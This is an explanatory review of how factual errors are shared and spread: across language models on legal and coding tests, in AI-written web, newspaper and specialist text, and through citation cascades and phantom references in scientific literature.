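Single questions can show that models share errors, but not how often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 305 four-option questions. They report that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is good evidence of shared error, though the figure lacks a baseline. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the baseline is much higher, because a question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

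The majority vote is easier to interpret. The models were right 75% of the time on average, and a majority of 15 independent models with that accuracy would be right on about 98% of questions. The actual majority was right on 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models therefore often failed on the same questions, which may be partly because some questions were hard for all of them.

Only five of the 305 questions were missed by all 15 models. Of those five, one relied on a document that the prompt didn't include, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Similarly, in *When Citations Mislead?*, only 0.24% of the legal claims were misjudged by all seven models, and 8.54% by at least three. The paper concludes that most errors are specific to one model. That may be right, but 0.24% is still a high rate for seven models to be wrong together.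 If their errors were independent, each would have to misjudge about 42% of claims to produce it.

Explanatory prose may contain more errors than these tests suggest. When Manrique and colleagues asked the same models for written answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and in a sample, only about half of the laws the models cited were the right ones. The paper doesn't report how often two models made the same mistake in their written answers, the figure a publisher would most need.

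*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the American states to test three legal research tools that retrieve statutes before answering. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time, Lexis+ AI 64%, and STARA, a research system from Stanford, 83%.

The two commercial tools erred in opposite directions. Westlaw AI tended to find laws that didn't exist, and Lexis+ AI missed most of those that did. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefit. Alabama may and Alaska may not, but Westlaw AI answered yes for both and Lexis+ AI answered no for both. Based on the reported error counts, both tools were wrong on at most about 10% of questions, compared with the 15% expected if their errors were independent. Disagreement between the tools would usually have warned a lawyer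 who consulted both that one was wrong, but not which one.

### When the models are right and the reference is wrong

As in the exam studies, some apparent shared errors come from a faulty answer key. One of Epstein's questions asked how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive antibiotics after rheumatic fever. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current rule but were marked wrong, because Epstein, a practising doctor, had taken the answer from a 2017 review that predated a 2020 change to the guideline. Epstein later corrected the key.

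The survey used as the reference for the unemployment questions takes government lawyers six months to compile, but it also had gaps. Afane and colleagues checked 181 cases in which STARA appeared to have found a law that didn't exist, and in 135 of them the law was real and the survey had missed it. In one case all three tools found a Missouri provision that the survey lacked, so their agreement was more reliable than the official document.

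### Engineering: invented package names

Tests of engineering explanations mostly concern software. In other areas, the evidence is limited to errors in published text that models could repeat. Gracia found that websites still copy 60 officially corrected mistakes in Internet standards, including one that tells engineers to start a connection with a "larger" window of data when it should say "smaller". Gracia didn't ask any models about these mistakes.

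Programming tutorials tell readers which packages, or ready-made pieces of code, to install from public registries. Models sometimes invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek about 40,000 programming requests each and checked whether the packages they mentioned were in the Python and JavaScript registries. The models dated from October 2025 to March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same rate as for the better commercial models of 2024.

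All five models invented the same 104 package names, out of 2,282 invented names in the study. Those 104 account for 42% of all the times a model mentioned an invented package. They came up about 26 times each on average, and the other names fewer than twice. Some of this concentration is automatic, because frequent names have more chances to appear in every model's output. Still, a reader who sees an invented name has a good chance of finding it in the output of another company's model too.

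These errors are shared in that the models invented the same package names, though not necessarily in response to the same request, so two tutorials on one task might still name different packages. On average, pairs of models had 22% of their invented names in common. The overlap was highest between DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's (34%) and close to the lowest between Anthropic's two models (18%), so brand was again a poor predictor of overlap.

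Some of the common names seem to come from applying a naming pattern where it doesn't hold. Ember, a JavaScript framework, has modules with names such as @ember/service. Many JavaScript packages that developers install separately have names of the same form. All five models treated Ember's modules as separate packages too, although these modules come only inside the main Ember package. Churilov suggests that tutorials that call a package by an informal name may be another cause. Neither explanation has been tested.

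Churilov's study took only one answer per request, so it can't show how often a model repeats an invented name when asked the same thing again. Names did recur across different requests, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned invented packages 1,098 times using 605 names. Churilov set out to repeat an earlier study of 16 models by Spracklen and colleagues, which found that, at least in 2024, 81% of invented names were each produced by only one model.

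An earlier version of Churilov's paper listed 127 common names, but the researcher had again mistaken some correct answers for shared errors: 26 of the entries turned out to be correct code in which a module and its package have different names.

An invented package name can do more harm than a wrong date, since an attacker can register it and wait for readers to install whatever is there. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, at least one of them with malicious code. Checking that a package exists does not rule out a mistake. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer, and half of the names their detector flagged belonged to real packages that were low-quality lookalikes of well-known ones. They don't report how often different models chose the same lookalike. Churilov's figures exclude such names because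 a wrong package that exists passes the registry check.

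## Surveys of published text: how much is written with AI and how accurate it is

The models in these tests gave their wrong answers to researchers, and an editor might have caught some of those errors before publication. Several teams have instead sampled published text and estimated how much of it AI wrote, and two of them also checked facts.

Newspapers and scientists rarely disclose their use of AI, so surveys depend on AI-text detectors, programs that judge from the wording whether a model wrote a text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) read 200 articles, each from a different newspaper, that software had flagged as at least partly AI-written. Only seven articles disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI and two banned it. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to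 curb the surge* (Price, 2026) cites a study in which 76 of about 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 disclosed the use of AI.

### How detectors work and where they fail

Language models tend to choose likelier words than people do. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) explains that the simplest detector runs a text through a language model and averages the likelihood the model assigns to each word. A high average suggests that AI wrote the text. Binoculars, a more refined detector, measures how improbable the text is under one model, then divides that by how improbable a second model's predictions for the same text are under the first model.

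Formal human writing can also be predictable, which makes it harder to measure AI use in legal text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that Binoculars was right 91.7% of the time on a collection of contract provisions. If only a few per cent of texts were written with AI, errors that frequent could outnumber them.

Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Pangram's developer pairs human texts with AI texts that closely match them, so the network has to learn differences in writing rather than topic. Pangram scores a long document in segments and then labels the whole as human, mixed or AI.

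The best detectors now make few mistakes on text that a model wrote from start to finish. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of such texts and flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did about as well with only a prompt. The surveys of published text used earlier or free versions of Pangram, which are less accurate in some conditions.

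Text that a person wrote and a model edited is harder to classify, partly because there is no agreement on how much editing counts as AI use. In one test collection that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edits changed a median of 2% of the words, while Pangram ignores editing below a threshold. The surveys count "mixed" labels as AI use, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found much higher false-positive rates when those labels were counted that way.

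False positives matter more when AI text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 97% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. About 2% of its flags would be wrong if AI wrote 35% of the texts, but about half of its flags would be wrong if AI wrote 1%.

Even a perfect detector of AI text could not show where the facts came from. It would miss a journalist who took only a date from a model, and it might flag an accurate note that a lawyer wrote and had a model polish. The share of AI text is therefore only a rough guide to how many publishers take their facts from models.

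### How much of the web is written with AI

In August 2026 the Pew Research Center published *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language web pages, 10,000 from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, through Open Pangram, a free version of the Pangram AI-text detector. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Many of the others were older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

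That second figure comes from a much smaller group of pages, because only 10% to 15% have a publication date in their code. Dated pages are not a random sample of the web. They are probably more often news articles and blog posts, which would make them more relevant here.

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when there was almost no AI text, so false positives explain little of the 10%. Its labels for individual pages are less reliable. Pew compared them with labels from a commercial version, Pangram 3.3, and the two matched on 96% of pages. But both versions labeled most pages human, so they would often match by chance. Adjusted for chance, the agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If both versions flagged the same number of pages, about a third of the pages flagged by each would not be flagged by the other.

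In the first half of 2026, signs of AI appeared on 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The tenfold gap between .com and .gov is imprecise because only five of the 669 .gov pages were flagged. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages and found a fivefold gap, with 29.5% for .com and 5.8% for .gov in August 2026. A publisher that copies from a .gov site is still much less likely to copy AI text than one that copies from a .com site.

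Their overall estimates are much higher than Pew's, at about 24% of pages in all languages and 32.8% of English pages, although they used the same free detector. They set it to flag pages more readily and added a second detector for English. They also corrected for false alarms and misses, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. If the true share is 32.8%, Pew's method would have to miss about seven in ten pages with AI text to arrive at 10%. This is possible if most of those pages had only light AI editing. Any estimate of how much of the web is "written with AI" therefore depends on whether such editing counts.

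Page counts are also a poor measure of what people read. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked websites but only 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones. Graphite, a marketing firm, reports that AI-generated articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT results. The obscure pages may still matter, since developers collect them to train later models.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated the share of newly published websites written with AI. They took 33 monthly samples of one page per site from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph of each English page through Pangram, an AI-text detector. By mid-2025, models had written or helped write about 35% of the new sites. The share was close to zero before ChatGPT, so false positives can't have contributed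 much.

AI sites were also more alike in meaning. On a measure like the one Jiang and colleagues used, the average similarity between two AI sites was 0.070, compared with 0.053 for other sites. Both scores are low because two random websites rarely discuss the same thing. Months with more AI text also had more similar sites overall, with a correlation of 0.47. The higher similarity between AI sites could just mean that they cover a narrower set of topics, so it isn't evidence of shared errors.

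### AI text in newspapers

Newspapers are more like the publishers in the deadline case. Russell and colleagues collected about 186,000 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and another 4% mixed, about 9% in all.

False positives probably had little effect on this total. In a separate set of opinion articles, the detector flagged 5 of the 5,029 published before December 2022. Missed or doubtful cases are a bigger uncertainty. When the researchers gave GPTZero 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, it classified 108 as human-written.

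AI text was more common in subjects that need technical explanation. The share was 16.1% for science and technology and 11.7% for health, compared with 5.2% for crime and justice. Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 had AI text in 1.7% of their articles, compared with 9.3% for smaller papers. Half of the smaller papers were below 3%, so a minority of heavy users raised the average.

Some AI text gets into newspapers without the reporter's knowledge. Of the articles that contained long quotations and that Pangram otherwise labelled human-written, 3.4% had a quotation that looked AI-written. A company's press office could have drafted such a quotation with a model and sent the same wording to every paper.

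### Two findings on accuracy

Russell and colleagues found far more errors in AI articles than in human ones. Dolezal and colleagues, who measured something different, found no significant loss of accuracy as AI text spread.

| | Russell and colleagues | Dolezal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text checked | 200 newspaper articles from summer 2025 | At most 250 web pages from August 2022 to May 2025 |
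| Checkers | The researchers | 50 paid annotators |
| What counted as false | Any factual error in the article, including invented quotations | Claims that reliable sources contradicted, with up to five claims checked per page |
| Comparison | AI-generated articles with human ones | Months with more AI text with months that had less |
| Result | Errors in 41% of AI articles and 5% of human ones | Correlation of −0.19, not statistically significant |

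In the newspaper study, one AI article said a programme due to end in 2027 would expire in June 2030. Another put the share of adult American women on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, at 52% instead of 19%. AI articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain such an error, but with only 100 articles in each group, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 3 to 20. Some of the gap may come from weak editing at the small papers that use AI most. If the researchers knew which articles Pangram had flagged, they may also have searched those harder for errors. They didn't check mixed articles, which made up 43% of the articles with AI text.

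Even an eightfold difference in error rates has a limited effect on newspapers as a whole, because Pangram labelled 17 articles human for every one it labelled AI-generated. At these rates, about 7% of articles would contain an error, compared with 5% if people had written them all. People would still have written about two-thirds of the articles with errors.

Dolezal and colleagues looked for a similar rise across the web by testing whether months with more AI text had a larger share of refuted claims. A model extracted factual claims from the sampled pages, and each annotator checked the claims from five pages. Together, the annotators checked an average of no more than seven or eight pages a month over 33 months.

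This null result comes from a test with little statistical power, as does the forecasting study's null result on whether people absorb models' errors. Suppose 41% of AI pages on the web had errors, the same rate as AI newspaper articles, and 5% of other pages did. If AI's share of pages rose steadily from zero to 35%, the overall error rate would more than triple, from 5% to nearly 18%. But each month's rate is based on only seven or eight pages and varies so much that the expected correlation is only about 0.3. The test would find a statistically significant correlation about 40% of the time.

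Still, a correlation as low as −0.19 would turn up less than 1% of the time under the same assumptions, so the result counts against the idea that AI pages in general contain as many errors as AI newspaper articles, at least errors of the kind annotators could detect. They could easily have missed a smaller difference. Comparing AI pages directly with human ones would have been a much stronger test. Dolezal and colleagues made that comparison for similarity and tone, but for accuracy they report only the monthly correlation.

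Checking claims by web search can miss some kinds of error, such as inaccurate quotations. Russell and colleagues found an article about a local board meeting in which most of the quotations did not match the transcript. An annotator searching the web for such a quotation would probably find nothing and mark it "not enough evidence", so it would not count as false. The annotators spent an average of 41 minutes on up to 25 claims, which is less than two minutes each for the full 25 and seldom enough to find and read a transcript.

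Web pages may also give a model fewer chances to be wrong, because a page of general advice can leave out the names and dates that a news report needs. *Sem-Detect* (2026) similarly found that human reviews of scientific papers contained an average of 0.32 false claims, while AI reviews averaged between 0.03 and 0.17, depending on the model. It suggests that the models made fewer specific claims. An explanation of a filing rule has to be specific, so the newspaper finding is the better guide to its accuracy, although neither study singled out explanations of regulation or science.

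### Law firms, consultancies and the trade press

There is much less data on specialist publishers. The largest sample of law-firm pages comes from *Are law firms using AI content to rank at the top*, by the marketing company CLM Sequoia. The company searched Google for 28 legal keywords in 24 American cities in February 2026 and analysed the law-firm pages that ranked in the top five. It reports that 21.4% of the pages were at least 70% AI text and that 54.7% had 5% or less.

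The company also found AI text on every personal-injury page, with a median of 3%, and concluded that almost every page is now published with some AI input. A detector that wrongly flagged a little text on each page would produce the same result. These pages exist mainly to attract new clients, so the finding may not apply to client notes explaining a new rule, which have a different audience and perhaps a more careful editor.

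Law360's survey *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 47% of law-firm attorneys used AI at least three times a week, up from 27% a year earlier. Legal research and document creation were among the main uses. AI text was still rare in academic legal writing in 2025. Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026) quotes an analysis by Julian Nyarko that found signs of it in 9 of 273 articles in top law reviews.

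For consultancies, the nearest comparison is research by financial analysts. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) found AI text in 105 (0.3%) of 32,516 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024, though the share may have risen since. For company blogs, *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) cites an estimate that AI generated 10.9% of articles from 246 Fortune 500 companies, but warns that some of the writers may only have used AI to polish their own text.

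*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that the AI share of press releases levelled off at around 15% on two large distribution services, PRWeb and PRNewswire. The same method gave 2% to 3% for releases from before ChatGPT, so the real share was probably a little lower.

There appear to be no comparable figures for consultancy reports, trade magazines or technical documentation. Estimates for related kinds of text range from 0.3% to about 21%. Out of twenty explanations of a new rule, AI might therefore have written most of the text in four of them, or in none.

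### A study that could find shared errors in print

Nobody appears to have tested whether the same false claim recurs in outlets that have no connection to each other. Russell and colleagues came closest when they grouped articles with matching text to study republishing. Pangram labelled 3.1% of articles AI-generated in groups of near-exact copies, which were mostly wire stories, and 14.3% among articles with similar content but different wording. Some of the latter may be AI rewrites of one source, but the researchers didn't compare the groups' factual errors.

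A study of shared errors would do best to start with regulations, technical standards and scientific papers whose official text settles specific facts, such as a deadline, a threshold or an exception. Half would date from 2018 to 2021, to show how often publishers shared errors before ChatGPT, and half from 2025 onwards, with the two halves matched for subject and complexity. For each document, the researchers would collect every explanation that a fixed list of law firms, trade magazines, consultancies and newspapers published within, say, 60 days. The list needs to be fixed because a search for a known false date would mostly find the outlets that printed it and miss those that got it right.

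Next, the researchers would have to separate reprints from articles that publishers wrote independently. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) does this for news, with chains of reprints and pairs of articles that two people judged to be independent reports of the same event. Relying on text similarity alone would be risky, because two publishers who separately ask one model about a rule may get nearly identical paragraphs. A filter for duplicates would then remove the cases the researchers are looking for. They would need to look for a credit line or a common press release before calling an article a copy.

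They would then record the deadline, threshold and other details that each article gives. "The end of September" and "30 September" have to count as the same answer. An article that mentions 30 September only to explain that the date has changed is not wrong, so the coding should also distinguish between repeating, endorsing and rejecting a claim, as *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) recommends. The coders should not know which articles a detector has flagged.

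Mistakes in matching could easily outnumber real shared errors. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. After the author corrected how the software extracted and classified citations, the figure fell to about 0.14%. Someone would have to check every apparent shared error against the article and the official text.

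The study would mainly measure the share of facts on which several independent publishers give the same wrong answer. If that share rose from 0.5% before 2022 to 2% now, the study would need about 850 facts from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is roughly 280 rules with three facts each. At twenty articles per rule, it would require about 5,700 articles per period, a small fraction of what Russell and colleagues scanned. The study would need a larger sample if errors about the same rule tend to occur together.

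An increase would not prove that models caused it, since publishers may also have cut their fact-checking. Researchers could ask the leading models the same questions on the day each rule comes out, before developers update the models, and check whether their wrong answers match those in print. They could also try to identify which company's model wrote each article. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though no model did better than 35% for texts from other developers. This would help show how many of twenty articles came from the same few models, at least if publishers printed the text largely unedited. This check would miss articles whose writers took only a date from a model, so the comparison between periods should include every article, whether or not it looks AI-written.

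## Errors traced from document to document

A survey can estimate how many articles contain errors, but tracing a particular error to its source requires working backwards through the documents that repeat it. Writers copied each other's mistakes long before language models existed, and the older cases show how far an error can spread without them.

### When copying makes sense

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of what they called informational cascades. In the model, people face the same choice one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not their evidence.

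Suppose a rule is so badly drafted that people who read it get the deadline right only 70% of the time. The deadline is either 30 June or 30 September, and beforehand both are equally likely. Ahmed reads the rule, takes it to mean 30 September and publishes that date. Beth reads it the same way and publishes the same date. (If she had read it as 30 June, her evidence and Ahmed's would have cancelled out, and the example assumes that she would then have trusted her own reading.)

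Carlos reads the rule as 30 June, but he has seen both articles and knows of two readings for September. If the deadline is in September, the chance of those three readings is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 14.7%. If it is in June, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 6.3%. September is therefore 70% likely, and Carlos sensibly prints it despite his own reading.

Dana writes next. She learns nothing from Carlos's article, because he would have printed 30 September whatever his own reading had been. She has the same two readings to weigh against her own, so she copies the date too, as does everyone after her. The first twenty articles therefore contain only two people's evidence, and the odds that their date is right are 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1. If twenty people had each printed their own reading and all agreed, the odds would be about 23 million to 1.

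No writer in this example is careless, since copying raises a later writer's chance of being right from 70% to about 84%. But copying also makes their errors correlated, so in the other 16% of cases all the later articles are wrong. If the twenty writers had never seen each other's work, their errors would have been independent, and the chance of most of them printing the wrong date would have been less than 2%.

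A cascade should be easy to break with stronger evidence, although beliefs in the scientific literature can be harder to dislodge. Suppose Erin phones the regulator, who tells her 30 June, and everyone knows that such calls give the right answer 95% of the time. Her evidence favours that date by 19 to 1, which outweighs the 5.4 to 1 against it, so later writers should switch to her date.

### Three routes to unfounded authority

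Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed the claim up to October 2007, and mapped the 675 citations between them that concerned it. The map shows a citation cascade, in which repeated citation increases a claim's authority without new evidence.

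One cause was *citation bias*, the neglect of papers with contrary results. Four papers from a single laboratory reported finding β amyloid or related molecules in patients' muscle fibres. Six others contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Over the next 12 years, 94% of the citations to these ten papers went to the four supportive ones.

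Later authors mostly left out the critical results, although no one had refuted them. Loyalty to one laboratory doesn't explain this, because two of the six critical papers came from that laboratory.

*Amplification* means citing papers that contain no data on the claim. An author who cites a review that cites another review adds to the claim's apparent support without any new experiment. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, the routes that lead from one paper to another through one or more citations. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths increased 777-fold, to 220,553. Path counts exaggerate the growth, since one new paper that cites a well-connected review can add thousands of paths. But 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by one research group, so a newcomer who followed the references back would probably have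 encountered the evidence as that group presented it.

Greenberg calls the remaining route *invention*. Several papers stated as fact that β amyloid builds up before other damage appears, but cited earlier papers that had offered this only as a hypothesis. Of 37 citations for some version of this claim, nine led to papers that contained nothing about the order of events. Three other papers cited a study as confirming the main belief, although the study had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients. Within ten years, those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

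To test how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated the network as if every supportive statement had also cited the equivalent critical papers available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then ranked among the authorities. Selective citation was therefore enough to create the imbalance, but Greenberg didn't test whether the belief is false.

Greenberg suggests that the belief may be an information cascade, but it fits the 1992 model only loosely. Carlos saw all the earlier articles and weighed them correctly, whereas many of these authors may never have heard of the critical papers, because no review mentioned them. They also had something to gain from agreeing, because funders want a strong hypothesis based on current literature. Eight of the nine grant proposals Greenberg obtained contained biased or invented citations.

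### Two figures about irrigation

Many papers on water or farming begin by stating that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025), Puy, Linga and colleagues used Greenberg's method to find out where these figures came from.

| | 40% of crops | 70% of fresh water |
|---|---|---|
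| Documents in the network | 764 | 2,926 |
| Citations between them | 660 | 2,803 |
| Paths ending in a document that doesn't contain the figure | 40% | 30% |
| Paths ending in a document that gives the figure with no data or source | 40% | 30% |
| Range of values that current data allow | 18–50% | 45–90% |

Adding the two kinds of ending together, Puy and colleagues conclude that about 80% of the paths for the crop figure and 60% of those for the water figure end without evidence. These totals may be somewhat high, because the paper's formula counts the documents that lead to each kind of ending and could count a document twice if it leads to both. But 11% of paths end in documents the researchers couldn't obtain, and some of those may contain no data either. Only about 1.5% of the documents that others cite for the figures contain original data.

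The oldest source with any basis for the 40% figure is a 1970s forecast that irrigation would have to supply 40% of the world's grain in 2000. The forecast predicted grain supply and didn't measure all crops. Only one later document in the network cites it, while at least six attribute the figure to a 2014 United Nations report that doesn't contain it.

Repeated claims lost qualifiers about as often as they gained them. In 9% of the paths, a cautious statement such as "up to 40%" became a plain statement of fact, and in about 8% the reverse happened. A writer who copies a number may add "approximately" without any new reason for doubt.

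A poorly supported figure can still be roughly right. In 95% of the simulations that Puy and colleagues ran with existing data, irrigation accounted for 70% to 85% of water withdrawals, so the usual figure may be slightly low. The crop figure looks weaker, since 80% of the simulations for wheat and maize came out below 40%. A reader who saw either figure in fifty papers could not have told which was better supported.

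Outside science, a number can spread on even weaker evidence. Puy and colleagues cite the claim that Americans use 500 million plastic straws a day, which came from a nine-year-old's estimate and helped prompt straw bans by Starbucks and Marriott.

### How copying gives itself away

An odd detail shared by two documents is much better evidence that one author copied from the other than agreement alone, which may only mean that both read the same good source.

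*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) reports that 14 of 51 studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs cited an irrelevant 1944 lecture on progress in chest surgery. The lecture's title doesn't suggest any connection to the operation, so a literature search wouldn't have found it, and Treasure concludes that authors must have passed the citation on to each other. Only two papers cited a directly relevant study that questioned whether the operation prolongs life. Treasure is a critic of the operation, but anyone can check these citation counts.

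Repeated misprints can also be evidence of copying. Suppose 100 reference lists give the wrong page number for a paper, but only 20 different wrong numbers appear. About 20 authors mistyped the number, and the other 80 must have copied someone else's mistake. Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how common copying is. According to Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014), in *Micropublications*, they found that authors had copied most of the citations in the sample from other papers' reference lists.

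Copying a reference entry means that nobody checked it, though the author may still have read the paper, since copying saves typing either way. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% pasted ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them.

Tracing an error from one document to another assumes that two people won't independently make the same strange mistake. That was a safe assumption for wrong page numbers, but it is less safe when both people use language models, because a model can give the same false reference to two authors who have never read each other's work.

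### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers, although no such technique exists. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced its history in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, and much of that history does not involve language models.

The journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed its articles in two columns. When someone digitised two of its papers from the 1950s, the software read across the gap between the columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. At that stage, the phrase existed only in the digital text of these papers, and no author had written it.

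In 2017 and 2019, "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers. The researchers had probably never seen the faulty scans. A mistranslation is likelier, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique. Both papers predate GPT-3, the earliest model known to repeat the phrase.

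Snoswell and colleagues then gave several models the text leading up to the phrase in the original papers and compared their continuations. GPT-2 and BERT, two older models, continued with other words. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", and the error persisted in later models from two competing companies, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, the free archive of the web, as the most likely source of the error.

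The phrase became more common in papers in the 2020s, which fits the idea that models were spreading it. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it. It is much harder to tell how many of their authors got it from a model. Asking a model to continue a passage from the original paper is an easy test if the model has seen the passage. The test doesn't show how often a model would produce the phrase when an author asks for a description of a laboratory method, because that request includes no text from the paper.

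The phrase could also have spread in other ways. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn scientific papers, reports that most of the papers containing the phrase had authors from Iran, who could have made the same translation mistake more than once. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers, suspected a mixture of causes. A model might have produced the phrase first, and a network of fraudsters might then have copied it from paper to paper. One of the papers matched an advertisement that offered authorship for sale.

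Whatever its source, the phrase got past reviewers and editors at several journals. A chemist was the first to comment on it publicly, in a November 2022 post on PubPeer, a forum for criticism of published papers. Some publishers were slow to accept that it was wrong. Elsevier defended its use in a 2024 paper by saying it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

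### An article that nobody wrote

*Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) recounts how, in December 2025, the education researcher and academic journal editor Ben Williamson came across a citation of a 2021 article, "Education governance and datafication", that was attributed to Williamson. Williamson had never written it. It was a phantom reference, a citation of a work that does not exist. Williamson could recognize this from memory, but most editors would have had to look the article up.

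Williamson traced the title through Google Scholar and, according to Digital Humanities Now, found a growing number of papers that cite it as a real source. The reference usually lists Nelli Piattoeva as co-author.

The title keeps reappearing partly because it is plausible. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a paper that traced the reference to a combination of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. After a model has written the names of two researchers who study data in education, "education", "governance" and "datafication" are likely words for a title. Models from different companies have learned much the same associations from the same literature, so they can produce the same title for users who have had no contact with each other.

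Models don't always converge like this. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, they got three different answers. Convergence is probably more likely when a researcher's real titles reuse a few terms, because fewer combinations are then plausible.

People can also copy the reference from one another, and scholarly search engines make this easier. According to Information Matters, Google Scholar lists publications and also works that it knows of only because other papers cite them. A careful author who doubts the reference and searches for the title will therefore find an entry for it and papers that cite it, which looks like confirmation. If the author then cites the article too, the next person to search will find one more paper citing it.

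It is hard to tell how much of the phantom reference's spread comes from copying and how much from models generating it again. The entry that Williamson saw listed no co-author, while the usual one includes Piattoeva. Someone who copies an entry normally keeps the names, so the difference suggests that models have produced the title more than once. Identical entries are weaker evidence of copying than identical misprints used to be, because two people asking the same model could also get the same entry. Even someone who had every paper that cites the phantom article would need the authors' drafts or chat histories to distinguish copying from generation.

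### How many phantom references reach print

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that 146,932 hallucinated citations entered four large collections of research papers in 2025. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers by looking for each title in two bibliographic databases. Software matched 95.1% of the references. They then removed references to non-academic sources, repaired titles the software had misread, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

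Some references remained unmatched even in papers from before ChatGPT, because of formatting problems and obscure publications. The researchers used that older rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. The estimate of 146,932 is therefore a statistical total that doesn't identify individual fakes. It also assumes that rates held steady from August 2025, when the data for at least one collection ended, until the end of the year.

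| Collection | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computing preprints) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law working papers) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

AI models are the likely cause. The rate of unmatched references rose most steeply from mid-2024, and it was higher in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44. Most of the increase came from papers with a small share of unmatched references, rather than from a few very bad papers. This suggests that authors had accepted some of a model's suggestions without checking them all.

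Editors and reviewers removed few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. arXiv's moderators let through an estimated 78.8%, although checking references isn't their job.

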